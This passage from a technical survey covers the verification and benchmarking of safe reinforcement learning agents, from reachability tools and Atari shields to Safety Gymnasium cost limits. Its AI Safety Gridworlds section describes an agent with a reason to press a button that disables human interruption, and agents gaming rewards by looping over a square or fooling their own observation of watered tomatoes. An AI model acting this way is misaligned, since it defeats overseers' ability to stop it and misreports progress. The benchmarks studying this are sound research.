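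2. It computes an enclosure of every action the actor could choose for states in this box.
3. The agent carries out the action at the centre of the enclosure, and the environment returns a reward and the next state.
4. The critic evaluates the set of states and actions, which produces a set of reward estimates.
5. The algorithm updates both networks to improve their usual performance and to shrink their output sets.

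For the critic, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln d

Here c is the centre of its output set, y is the target value, d is the width of the set, and η sets the weight on the width. The first term favours an accurate estimate and the second a narrow set. The actor's update similarly raises expected reward while penalising the width of its action set. Each point in an output set receives its own gradient, and the width penalty pulls all the points towards the centre.

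The earlier one-dimensional example, ẋ = u, shows why narrower outputs help. Over 5 seconds, plain intervals grow 117-fold with the controller u = −x, but only 2.7-fold with the gentler controller u = −0.2x. The gentler controller is also slower, leaving 36 per cent of the original deviation after 5 seconds, compared with 0.5 per cent for the first. A controller that always returned the same action would have a perfectly narrow output set but would ignore the state, so training has to balance narrow outputs against effective control.

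Wendl and colleagues report that their agents remained verifiable with input errors up to nine times larger than was possible for agents trained with standard reinforcement learning. The 2026 navigation results show a similar advantage without added sensor error. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the standard controller, but only 2.3 seconds for the robust one. CROWN-Reach split the problem into 640 pieces and took 135 seconds for the standard controller, compared with 25 pieces and 22 seconds for the robust one. JuliaReach and immrax verified only the robust controller, and immrax had to divide the initial set into 225 pieces.

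How easy a proof is therefore depends on the policy as well as the task. A controller that is harder to verify can still be safe. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the standard controller also avoids the obstacle and reaches the goal, and JuliaReach failed to verify it only because the tool was not precise enough.

The size of the benefit also depends on the tool. CORA was about 180 times faster on the robust controller, and CROWN-Reach was six times faster. Three of CORA's developers also helped develop the training method, which shrinks enclosures similar to those CORA computes, so the method may suit CORA especially well. But the robust controller was the only one that all four tools could verify, so the benefit is not limited to CORA.

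### Choosing a controller that is easier to analyse

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, make verification easier by using a controller that divides the state space into finitely many cells and applies one fixed action in each. A verification tool can then look up each cell's action instead of bounding a neural network's output, though it still has to enclose the system's motion.

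If the enclosure reaches an unsafe state, the ReachECO procedure looks for a different action at that step. If none works, it goes back one step and tries again, because a spacecraft or car may already be moving too fast to brake in time. Once it finds a safe sequence, it changes the actions only in the affected cells and repeats the verification, since the new actions may lead to states that the earlier analysis did not cover. If it gets back to the start without finding a safe sequence, it returns "unknown".

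Kresse and colleagues repaired unsafe controllers for docking, cruise control and a car task. The docking result is further evidence that a proof is possible despite the nonlinear speed limit. But it concerns a different controller, so we still don't know from this result whether the ARCH-COMP network obeys the limit from every state in its initial set.

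## Atari games, Pong and grid worlds

Cruise control, docking and the other closed-loop tasks come with equations of motion that a tool such as CORA can work with, but Atari games do not. An Atari game's rules are in machine code for a 1977 console, and researchers run that code in an emulator called Stella. The Arcade Learning Environment passes the agent's action to the emulator and returns the screen, the score and the number of lives left.

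Atari agents usually receive the screen as 84 × 84 greyscale pixels, or 7,056 numbers per frame, whereas an ACAS Xu network has five inputs. No single pixel gives the distance to an oncoming car, so even the input set X of a safety property is hard to write down. The actions are simpler than the inputs, with at most 18 combinations of joystick and fire button.

In a grid world, the agent moves between a small number of squares, and a program can list every state and compute exact probabilities.

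### Replacing the network with a decision tree

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a network as usual, then trained a decision tree to imitate it and verified the tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ball's horizontal position is below 12, that ends in an action. Each path through the tree is a short list of linear inequalities, which a solver can check without having to bound the outputs of neurons.

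VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network over several rounds. In each round, the current tree plays the game, the network labels each state the tree visited with the action it would have chosen, and VIPER trains a new tree on all the labels so far. The tree has to play because its own mistakes lead to states that the network rarely visits. VIPER also weights each state by the difference between the network's estimated value for its own choice and for the worst action. In Pong, the weight is close to zero when the ball is moving away, because all actions are worth about the same, and high when the ball is about to pass the paddle, because the wrong action loses the point. On Atari Pong, a tree with a perfect score needed 769 nodes with VIPER and 7,967 with DAGGER, an older method without these weights.

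Bastani and colleagues wrote a toy version of Pong with known rules so that they could give a full safety proof. The ball bounces off the top and sides of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle 8 units long along the bottom. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. The player loses if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle.

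The property requires every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen to return there within 40 steps. The ball's vertical speed is at least 1, so 40 steps are enough for it to cross the screen twice. The starting set includes every paddle position, so the same result applies again each time the ball returns. A proof over 40 steps therefore guarantees that the player never loses.

The tree had 31 nodes and, like the network, played perfectly in tests. The proof attempt still found a counterexample. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate from side to side and miss it. Either of two repairs fixed this, and the solver verified each in under 5 seconds. One added a check at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the faulty region. The other lengthened the paddle from 8 to 9 units, which makes the game easier without changing the policy.

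The original network did not lose when started from this counterexample, but the researchers could not tell whether it had other counterexamples. A proof about the tree does not apply to the network it imitates, so getting the guarantee requires using the tree instead of the network.

On the real Atari Pong, only robustness could be checked, because no model of the game's rules was available. For each of five random states, the check computed how far the inputs could change before the 769-node tree chose a different action, which took less than 3 seconds. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. However, Reluplex checked a neural network policy instead of the tree, so the times don't compare the solvers alone. Both policies received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of pixels, so the checks don't cover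 the program that extracts these numbers from the screen.

Later papers studied the trees themselves. *MoËT* (2019) combined several trees into one policy and tested it on five Gym tasks, including Pong. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), deep VIPER trees are too large for a person to work through. Tree size also matters for repairs, because Bastani and colleagues found both of their repairs by examining the counterexample by hand.

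### Running every possible game

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) kept the agents' original networks and checked them by running them in the games. Atari games are deterministic once started, and so were the agents. The only variation was a delay of 0 to 29 steps before the agent took control. Thirty runs therefore covered every possible playthrough, and a property that held in all 30 was proved for that setup.

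The researchers wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Each is an avoid property, defined by a set of unsafe states. Two examples are:

- **Assault:overheat.** The player's gun heats up when it fires, and the player loses a life if it overheats. A state is unsafe if the gun has just overheated, which a program detects from the colour of the heat bar on the screen.
- **Bowling:no-hit.** A state is unsafe if the player's ball has just missed all the pins.

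Overheating is easy to avoid, because the agent can stop firing even one frame before it happens. Giacobbe and Kroening call such a property shallow, meaning that the agent can still avoid any violation at some point in the 10 frames before it. Bowling:no-hit is not shallow, because the bad throw happens hundreds of frames before the ball misses.

Giacobbe and Kroening tested seven trained agents from five well-known algorithms (A3C, Ape-X, DQN, IQN and Rainbow). The agents satisfied the property in 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and property. All seven violated 24 of the 43 properties, including the one about overheating, and only four properties held for all seven. These figures depend on how strict the properties are. Bowling:no-strike, for example, counts every throw that isn't a strike as unsafe, and Giacobbe and Kroening describe their choice of properties as highly subjective.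 Failures on shallow properties are better evidence of a fault, since avoiding them takes almost no planning.

The DQN agent violated 26 of the properties in all 30 runs, and the IQN agent violated 21 in all 30. These results do not support the paper's concluding claim that violations are relatively rare. Agents with higher scores tended to have more safe runs (correlation 0.69), but a high score did not prevent violations of even the simple properties.

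The researchers then added a shield that uses the emulator to look ahead. Before each action, the shield searches for a safe continuation over the next few steps and blocks the action if there is none. With 18 actions and five steps there are almost 1.9 million possible sequences, but the shield tries the agent's own plan first and usually needs no others. Looking five steps ahead was enough for DQN and IQN to satisfy all the shallow properties, but not to prevent a bad throw in Bowling, which would require looking hundreds of frames ahead.

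Checking 30 runs covers every possible game only because nothing varies except the start. Gym's Atari games usually repeat each action for 3, 4 or 5 frames at random, which gives up to 3.5 billion different games after 20 decisions. An agent that passes all 30 runs could still fail when the repeats are random.

The shield also needs an exact simulator of the environment that it can run ahead of time, which a robot doesn't have. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with a learned model of the game, so its guarantees are only probabilistic. Marzari and colleagues noted in 2026 that researchers had demonstrated shields with guarantees mainly in small, discrete tasks.

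### Certifying that small pixel changes do no harm

Other research tests whether an attacker who slightly alters the screen can change the agent's actions. This is the same robustness property as in RL Benchmarks, but with thousands of inputs. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) trained agents called SA-DQN to keep their actions stable, and measured the share of actions during play that no permitted change could alter. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) reports this share as 100 per cent for Pong and Freeway, over 98 per cent for Bank Heist and over 47 per cent for RoadRunner. The attacker could change each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255, and the games were simplified versions of the usual ones.

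Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, used randomised smoothing, which does not require bounding the network's neurons. The method adds random noise to the screen many times and averages the network's score for each action. The averaged scores can change only gradually as the screen changes, so a clear lead for one action guarantees that a small enough change cannot overturn it. If q₁ and q₂ are the two highest average scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1, the guaranteed radius is

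r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The radius limits the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.

For example, if q₁ is 0.7, q₂ is 0.6 and σ is 1, then r is about 0.136. With brightness running from 0 to 1, an attacker could alter one pixel by 35 levels out of 255, or all 7,056 pixels of one frame by 0.4 levels each, without changing the action. More noise increases the radius but also tends to bring the two scores closer together, so the best noise level differs between games.

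Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods and found that every one was much easier to certify on Freeway than on Pong. In Freeway, where a bird crosses a busy road, the agents could tolerate noise up to σ = 1. In Pong, the best range was σ = 0.01 to 0.03. The certified radius in Pong also rose and fell periodically, and they suggest it is larger when the ball is flying towards the paddle.

To certify the score as well, they listed every action the attacker could force at each step, followed all the resulting games and took the lowest score. In Pong, this gave a useful bound only for very small changes.

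Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certified the score directly, even if some actions change. Their attacker has a total budget B for the whole game and can save it for the moments that matter most. If an agent playing with noise achieves a certain result with probability p, no such attacker can push that probability below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

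An agent that wins 95 per cent of its games with noise would still win at least 74 per cent against an attacker with B = σ, and at least 36 per cent with B = 2σ.

Kumar and colleagues used a version of Pong that ends after one point, or about 100 steps. Their protected agent's certified win rate was higher than an unprotected agent's win rate under a real attack. They found that the certificates do not scale to a full game. Judging by the formula, this is probably because an attacker who changes every frame by the same amount needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of frames. If a budget of B = σ covers 100 frames, 2,500 frames require B = 5σ, and the guarantee falls from 74 per cent to 0.04 per cent.

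As in RL Benchmarks, a robust action is not necessarily safe. A Freeway agent that always walks into the same car could be perfectly robust, but it would violate Giacobbe and Kroening's property forbidding collisions with cars. The smoothing results apply only to the agent that plays with noise or averaged scores, and they hold with high confidence rather than certainty because they rely on sampling.

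Two papers from 2025 still used a few of the same games. *CAMP in the Odyssey* trains agents to have a larger certified radius and tests them on one-point Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist, along with CartPole and a driving task. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* considers an attacker who corrupts the training data instead of the screen. For Freeway and Breakout, it certifies how much of the data the attacker can corrupt without changing an action or pushing the expected score below a bound.

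### A three-cell grid

If the environment is random, a safe policy may still fail. Probabilistic model checking computes the probability of failure from a list of states and transition probabilities.

For example, suppose a robot moves along three cells in a row. The left cell is a hazard, the robot starts in the middle, and its policy is always to move right. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips to the left with probability 0.2. A successful move from the right-hand cell leaves the robot in place because of a wall.

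Let m(k) and r(k) be the probabilities of entering the hazard within k steps from the middle and right-hand cells. Both are 0 for k = 0. After that,

- m(k) = 0.2 + 0.8 r(k − 1)
- r(k) = 0.2 m(k − 1) + 0.8 r(k − 1)

| Steps | From the middle | From the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.232 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.258 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 0.398 | 0.273 |

If the property allows a risk of at most 0.25, the policy satisfies it over three steps but violates it over four. Without a time limit, the robot is certain to enter the hazard eventually, since two slips in a row are always possible. If the right-hand cell were a goal that ended the run, the risk would stay at 0.2 for any number of steps.

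### Frozen Lake and Taxi

COOL-MC, a tool that Dennis Gross and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies this calculation to trained neural networks by connecting Gym-style agents to the model checker Storm. It starts from the initial state, runs the network to choose an action, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. Because the network runs on one state at a time, the tool doesn't need to bound its outputs over a set of states. The difficulty therefore depends far more on the number of states than on the size of the network.

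Frozen Lake, one of Gym's simplest tasks, is a 4 × 4 grid with four holes. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right. On slippery ice, each move goes in the chosen direction or one of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability 1/3.

Working through the standard map shows that, with no step limit, the best possible policy reaches the goal with probability 14/17, about 82 per cent, and falls into a hole in the other 18 per cent of runs. A property that required a 90 per cent chance of reaching the goal would therefore be false for every policy. A policy that always tries to move up never falls into a hole, because it can slip left or right but never down, and the top row has no holes. It also never reaches the goal, so a useful property has to cover reaching the goal as well as avoiding holes.

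In Taxi, the agent picks up a passenger and drives to one of four destinations. The grid has 25 squares and the passenger can be in five places (the four stops or the taxi), which makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. A fuel gauge with 10 levels would increase this to 5,000, and each further variable would multiply the total. For the same reason, it is impossible to list the states of an Atari game, whose 128 bytes of memory have about 10³⁰⁸ possible settings.

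### Probabilities without a grid

Continuous tasks have infinitely many states, so a verification tool has to group them. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used an early version of this approach to compute upper bounds on the failure probability of controllers for the pendulum and CartPole tasks, where the controllers' actions sometimes fail. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extended the approach to policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities set by a neural network.

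These probabilities vary within a group of states, so the tool computes a lower and an upper bound for each action and uses the worst case. In the three-cell grid, suppose the tool could only place the chance of moving left between 0.1 and 0.3. Its upper bound for three steps would then be 0.363, too high to verify a limit of 0.25, even though the true value is 0.232. Splitting the groups narrows the bounds but takes longer.

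Bacci and Parker tested three tasks. In the bouncing ball task, the agent must hit a ball often enough to keep it bouncing. In cruise control, it must not hit the car in front, and in the pendulum task, it must keep a pole close enough to upright to recover. The table gives the range of results across different settings of the tool.

| Task | Steps | Upper bound on failure probability | Time (minutes) |
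|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, small initial set | 20 | 0 | 1–2 |
| Bouncing ball, large initial set | 20 | 0 to 0.63 | 30–111 |
| Cruise control | 7 | 0.031 to 0.62 | 29–176 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 69–71 |

These ranges are wide because of the tool, not the policy, so a high bound is not evidence that a policy is dangerous. With the large initial set, grouping the ball's states into rectangles gave a bound of 0.63. Switching to octagons, with all other settings the same, was enough to prove that the ball never stops bouncing within 20 steps.

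A low bound can also depend on the short horizon. The cruise control task allows the agent to start 3 metres behind a car travelling at 28 metres per second, while itself travelling at 32. The agent can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared, so the gap would have to shrink by 8 metres before the speeds matched. If the initial set includes this combination, even the hardest braking leads to a collision after about 0.84 seconds. A bound of 0.031 is then possible only because the seven steps end before that.

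### AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) tests agents when the reward leaves out part of what the designer wants. Its nine small environments cover eight safety problems. Each environment gives the agent a reward and also computes a performance score that the agent never sees, whereas the cost in Safety Gymnasium is available during training. An agent that has learned to earn a high reward can still have a low performance score.

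In the side-effects task, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never move it again. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent can still push it back. The reward depends only on the steps taken and whether the agent reaches the goal, while the performance score also penalizes trapping the box.

The interruption task has a square where the agent may be stopped for the rest of the run, as if a human operator had switched it off. A button elsewhere in the grid disables the interruption. Pressing it takes a detour but guarantees that the agent reaches the goal, so an agent that maximises reward has a reason to press it.

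Two tasks test reward gaming. In a boat race, the agent is supposed to drive laps and is rewarded for crossing certain squares in the right direction. It can also collect this reward by going back and forth over one of those squares. In the other, the agent waters tomatoes and is rewarded for every tomato that appears watered. One square changes the agent's observation so that all the tomatoes look watered, although they keep drying out.

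Leike and colleagues tested two standard agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the environments satisfactorily. A collision property would miss all these failures, because none of them requires the agent to hit anything. With so few states, a model checker could easily prove that the box never ends up in a corner or that the agent never presses the button, but only if someone had thought to specify that property. In the tomato task, the property must also refer to the real tomatoes. If it used the agent's observations, as a step-wise property does, an agent that stayed on the misleading square would pass.

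## Safety Gymnasium and other suites that count violations during test runs

Most researchers who train agents to be safe test the trained agent over many runs rather than try to prove that violations are impossible. They add up the cost that the environment returns in each run and compare the average with a limit. The robots in these suites are more complicated than those in the verification benchmarks, but the results are only estimates from a sample of runs.

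### Reward under a cost limit

The usual formulation is a constrained Markov decision process. For a policy π, let J_r(π) be the expected total reward in an episode and J_c(π) the expected total cost. Training looks for the policy that maximises

J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is a limit that the researcher chooses.

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the common Lagrangian method for solving this. It replaces the reward r with r − λc, where c is the cost and λ is a penalty weight of at least zero. During training, λ changes according to

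λ ← λ + α(J_c(π) − d)

where α is a small step size. If d is 25, the average cost is 40 and α is 0.01, λ rises by 0.15 and unsafe behaviour becomes more expensive. Once the average cost drops below 25, λ falls again. In practice the cost often swings around the limit instead of settling.

Because the limit applies to an expected total, a policy can satisfy it and still violate safety regularly. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this limit with an instantaneous constraint, which must hold at every time step. An instantaneous constraint is much closer to the avoid properties in closed-loop verification.

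### Safety Gym and Safety Gymnasium

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite for measuring progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. Its designers expected training to move from simulators into the real world, where mistakes made during learning would do damage. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei therefore measure the cost over all of training as well as the reward and cost per episode.

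Safety Gym has three robots: Point, which moves and turns on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has to reach a goal, press the correct button or push a box to a target. The obstacles include

- hazards, which are circles on the floor that the robot must not enter
- vases, which it must not touch or move
- pillars, which are fixed
- gremlins, which are objects that move around
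- wrong buttons

The robot detects these objects with simulated lidar, which gives separate readings for each kind of object. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route.

In the standard tasks, each step with any unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost limit of 25, which lets an agent violate a constraint in 2.5 per cent of its steps. Safety Gym leaves the choice of limit to the user, but later researchers often kept 25.

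Ray and colleagues compared two safe training methods with ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, on the 18 tasks with constraints. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the penalty weight λ to PPO, removed 97 per cent of PPO's cost above the limit but kept only 24 per cent of its reward. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which is designed to keep the policy within the limit at every update, kept 78 per cent of the reward but removed only 41 per cent of the excess cost.

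*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended Safety Gym after the software connecting it to its physics simulator, MuJoCo, lost support. It added two robots, camera images, tasks with several agents, and a pair of robot hands whose finger joints must stay within set angles. It also added velocity tasks, in which a simulated walker or swimmer earns more reward by moving faster but commits a violation if it moves too fast.

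The paper's results table gives reward as a fraction of PPO's and cost as a multiple of the limit of 25, so a cost of 1 or less is a pass. The table below shows four of the 26 single-agent tasks, with reward first and cost second. TRPO-Lagrangian applies the same penalty weight to TRPO, an older relative of PPO.

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reach goal | 1.00 / 1.93 | 0.47 / 1.50 | 0.72 / 0.91 | 0.78 / 1.10 |
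| Car, press button | 1.00 / 16.09 | 0.01 / 0.47 | −0.04 / 1.08 | 0.08 / 1.75 |
| Doggo, reach goal | 1.00 / 2.28 | 0.05 / 0.00 | 0.18 / 0.69 | 0.30 / 0.50 |
| Humanoid, velocity | 1.00 / 38.42 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 2.38 | 0.71 / 0.01 |

PPO's cost of 38.42 on the Humanoid task is about 960 units per episode. If each unsafe step costs 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the agent exceeded the speed limit on about 96 per cent of steps. The safe methods earn about 30 per cent less reward than PPO, and two of the three meet the cost limit.

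The navigation tasks are harder. Ji and colleagues tested eight safe methods on 20 of them, and only 73 of the 160 combinations of method and task met the limit. Some of those agents met it by achieving almost nothing. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on the Car button task but earned only 1 per cent of PPO's reward, so it must have pressed very few buttons, if any.

The scores also depend on how a method is implemented. On the Car button task, the original implementation of the FOCOPS method reached 6.02 times the limit on safety violations, while Ji and colleagues' version reached 1.21 times the limit. The original also earned 13 times as much reward, so the two versions balanced reward and safety quite differently.

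### What an average cost hides

Two agents can meet a limit of 25 by averaging 25 units of cost per episode, yet violate safety at different rates. One may incur 25 units in every episode. The other may complete 39 episodes without a violation and then spend all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in a hazard, so it violates safety in 2.5 per cent of episodes.

Which agent is preferable depends on what the cost represents. If a hazard is a hot area that slowly damages the robot, 25 short visits may be harmless, but 1,000 steps in a row may destroy it. If each unit of cost is a collision with a person, the agent that hits someone in every episode is clearly worse, and even an average cost of 1 would be unacceptable.

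Averaging over tasks can also hide failures. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe methods stayed within the limit on the velocity tasks. For TRPO-Lagrangian, this is true only of its average cost over the six tasks, which was 0.98. Its cost on Humanoid was more than twice the limit.

### How much a clean test record proves

Counting the episodes with at least one violation gives a more useful number than average cost, but a finite test can only bound it. Suppose that an agent has a violation in a fraction p of all episodes. The probability that N independent episodes are all clean is (1 − p)^N. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value for which this probability is 0.05:

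(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = −3.00, and for small p this is close to

p = 3/N

The failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3 per cent after 100 clean episodes, as in the first Particle World test. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean episodes. At 1,000 steps each, that is 30 million steps, three times as many as Ray and colleagues used to train a Point or Car agent.

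The bound holds only if the policy is fixed and the test episodes are drawn from the same distribution as the episodes the agent will face in operation. It also does not hold if researchers test many agents and keep only those with no violations. If 250 agents each committed a violation in 3 per cent of episodes, about 12 of them would, by luck, complete 100 episodes without one. Testing the selected agents again on new episodes avoids this problem.

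### Setting the limit to zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive limit on expected cost makes no sense when any violation is a catastrophe, so they set the limit, d, to 0. Since cost is never negative, an expected cost of 0 means that the probability of a violation is also 0.

This limit causes problems for existing methods. In the Lagrangian update, J_c(π) − 0 can never be negative, so λ can rise but never fall. If λ starts too low, the agent stays unsafe for a long time, and if it grows too high, the agent becomes permanently overcautious. Whenever CPO cannot meet the limit within one update, it uses the whole update to reduce cost and ignores the reward.

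SB-TRPO first estimates the largest cost reduction that a single small update could achieve. It then requires the update to achieve only a fixed share of that reduction, 75 per cent in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, if any policy achieves zero cost, an idealised version converges to zero cost and to the best reward among such policies. The proof assumes exact updates and a finite number of states, whereas the real algorithm estimates its updates from sampled runs.

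The SB-TRPO paper compares its method with ten earlier ones on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, all with the limit on violations set to 0. Besides the usual averages, it reports the safety probability, which is the share of episodes with no violations, and the safe reward, which is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as 0. The table shows some of the results for Point Goal at its hardest level.

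| Method | Safe reward | Safety probability | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 1.6 | 68% | 18 |
| FOCOPS | 2.2 | 34% | 88 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.3 | 47% | 42 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 | 79% | 17 |
| CPO | −1.3 | 86% | 9.3 |
| C-TRPO | −2.2 | 88% | 8.7 |

SB-TRPO has the best balance of reward and safety in this table, but it still violated a constraint in about one episode in three. Its average cost of 18 would have met the usual limit of 25. CPO and C-TRPO, a variant of CPO, were safer but useless at the task. Their total rewards were negative, which suggests that the robot ended up further from the goal than it started, since the reward comes from approaching and reaching the goal. A robot that never moved would earn about 0 and violate no constraints unless it started in a hazard.

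On the other six tasks, SB-TRPO's safety probability was 66 per cent for Car Goal, 71 for Car Push, 79 for Point Push, 98 for Swimmer Velocity, 99 for Car Circle and 100 for Hopper Velocity. The Hopper figure is rounded, because the average cost was 0.00028, not 0.

Average cost and the percentage of episodes with a violation can rank agents in opposite orders. On Swimmer Velocity, a method called CUP had a lower average cost than SB-TRPO (0.14 compared with 0.87) but violated the speed limit in more episodes (10 per cent compared with 2 per cent). SB-TRPO's violations lasted much longer, with a cost of roughly 40 per violating episode compared with 1.4 for CUP.

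Wagner and colleagues also raised the limit for the earlier methods to 15. On the easier tasks, the agents used the extra allowance and became less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly. Even with a limit of 0, no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. The researchers recommend adding a safeguard that operates while the agent is in use.

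### Safety filters and the price of safety

A safety filter is such a safeguard. Like the shields in the navigation and Atari tasks, it replaces any action that would make a later failure unavoidable. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that this need not reduce performance, though engineers often assume it does because the filter limits what the agent can try.

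The theorem uses the largest safe set, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A car that is too close and too fast to brake in time is outside this set even though it has not crashed yet. A perfect filter leaves an action unchanged if the next state is certain to be in the set, and otherwise substitutes an action that keeps the state there. The main conditions are that

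- a perfect filter exists
- every training episode starts in the largest safe set
- the rules of the environment and the rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded
- the agent keeps the same filter after training

Under these conditions, the agent never fails during training, and the best policy with the filter earns as much as the best safe policy without it. The best safe policy never chooses an action that the filter would replace, so the filter does not reduce its reward. Every policy is safe once its actions pass through the filter, so no filtered policy can earn more than the best safe policy.

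The theorem concerns the best policy that training could eventually reach. An algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks also converges with the filter, but the theorem does not establish how quickly. It also does not provide a way to build a perfect filter. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard exact method does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, while Safety Gymnasium agents receive more than 40 observations.

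For their experiments they therefore trained a neural network to estimate which states are safe and another policy to act as a fallback. They tested two filters with the Car robot:

- The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate. It reduced violations but did not eliminate them.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car reaches a state known to be safe, such as a complete stop. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks.

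Agents trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as an agent trained without one, and more than CPO in the same number of steps. On the Circle task, where the car earns reward for driving fast around a circle inside a square wall, the rollout-based filter led to clearly higher reward than the other methods.

These results support the theorem but do not quite test it, because neither filter is perfect. The rollout-based filter rejects even safe actions if the fallback policy cannot stop the car afterwards. The tasks were also easier than the standard ones, because the goal, the wall and the four pillars stayed in the same places, whereas Safety Gym rearranges its layouts.

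To guarantee safety, the rollout-based filter also needs an exact simulator that it can run ahead of time, as the Atari shield does. The guarantee further depends on stopping being safe, which is true here only because nothing else moves. In a task with gremlins, one of them could hit a stationary car.

### Operations planning and faster simulation

In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier suites for concentrating on robots. Unlike most robot tasks, industrial planning involves many interacting rules and mixes yes-or-no decisions with continuous quantities. Their nine environments include chemical production, fuel blending, supply chains and power grids.

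In the power generation task, the agent decides which generators to run and how much electricity each produces. It incurs cost if it restarts a generator too soon, changes its output too quickly or overloads a transmission line. The environment corrects many invalid decisions before carrying them out, so the cost partly measures what the agent attempted rather than what happened to the grid.

Failing to meet demand reduces the reward in the generation task but counts as a cost in a related task about where to build new power plants. An agent could therefore have zero cost in the generation task while leaving customers without electricity.

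Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, argue that earlier suites are too slow. Safety Gymnasium runs most of its simulations on ordinary processors, which makes it slow to repeat an experiment or tune each method fairly. CRAX runs both simulation and training on a graphics processor and trains agents up to 200 times faster. It has eight tasks with three levels of difficulty. Some of the tasks are new, including one in which a spider-like robot must keep certain legs off the ground.

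Tomilin and colleagues trained each agent for 500 million steps and usually repeated the training with ten random seeds. None of the seven safe methods was best on every task, and learning safe behavior from camera images remained largely unsolved.

However, CRAX keeps the older definition of safety. A policy counts as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. Even if none of the 128 episodes had a violation, the failure rate could still be 2.3 per cent. The faster simulator could provide much stronger evidence. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a test as long as one training run would contain 500,000 episodes, and finding no violations in them would bound the failure rate at 6 in a million.

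### Why formal proofs are difficult in these suites

The neural networks are not the main obstacle, because they are small enough that checking them one step at a time is feasible. Wagner and colleagues used two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and Ray and colleagues used two layers of 256, the same size as the ARCH-COMP docking controller. Such a check would still raise the same question as in Particle World about which combinations of lidar readings can occur.

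A closed-loop proof is much harder because Safety Gymnasium does not supply equations of motion, as Oh and colleagues point out. MuJoCo calculates the motion one step at a time, including the forces when a robot's foot hits the ground or a box hits a pillar. These forces appear and disappear abruptly. If the possible states include some in which the foot touches the ground and others in which it doesn't, the tool has to follow both cases, and the number of combinations grows with every step.

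The tool must also bound the lidar function, which maps the positions of all the objects to dozens of readings. Because the layout is random, the initial set must include those positions too. Ten hazards alone would add 20 variables, more than the entire state of the ARCH-COMP quadrotor. In the goal tasks, a new goal also appears at a random position whenever the robot reaches the old one.

Finally, the policies are often random. Wagner and colleagues trained policies that draw each action from a normal distribution centred on the network's output, so even a well-trained robot beside a hazard has some chance of steering into it. A verifier would normally have to replace the random choice with the network's average action, and would then be checking a different policy from the one measured in the test runs.

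Of the methods in this group of studies, the rollout-based filter comes closest to a proof. It avoids most of these difficulties by checking one simulated future at a time instead of a whole set of states. Its guarantee covers the car and filter together, so it does not show that the trained policy would be safe without the filter.

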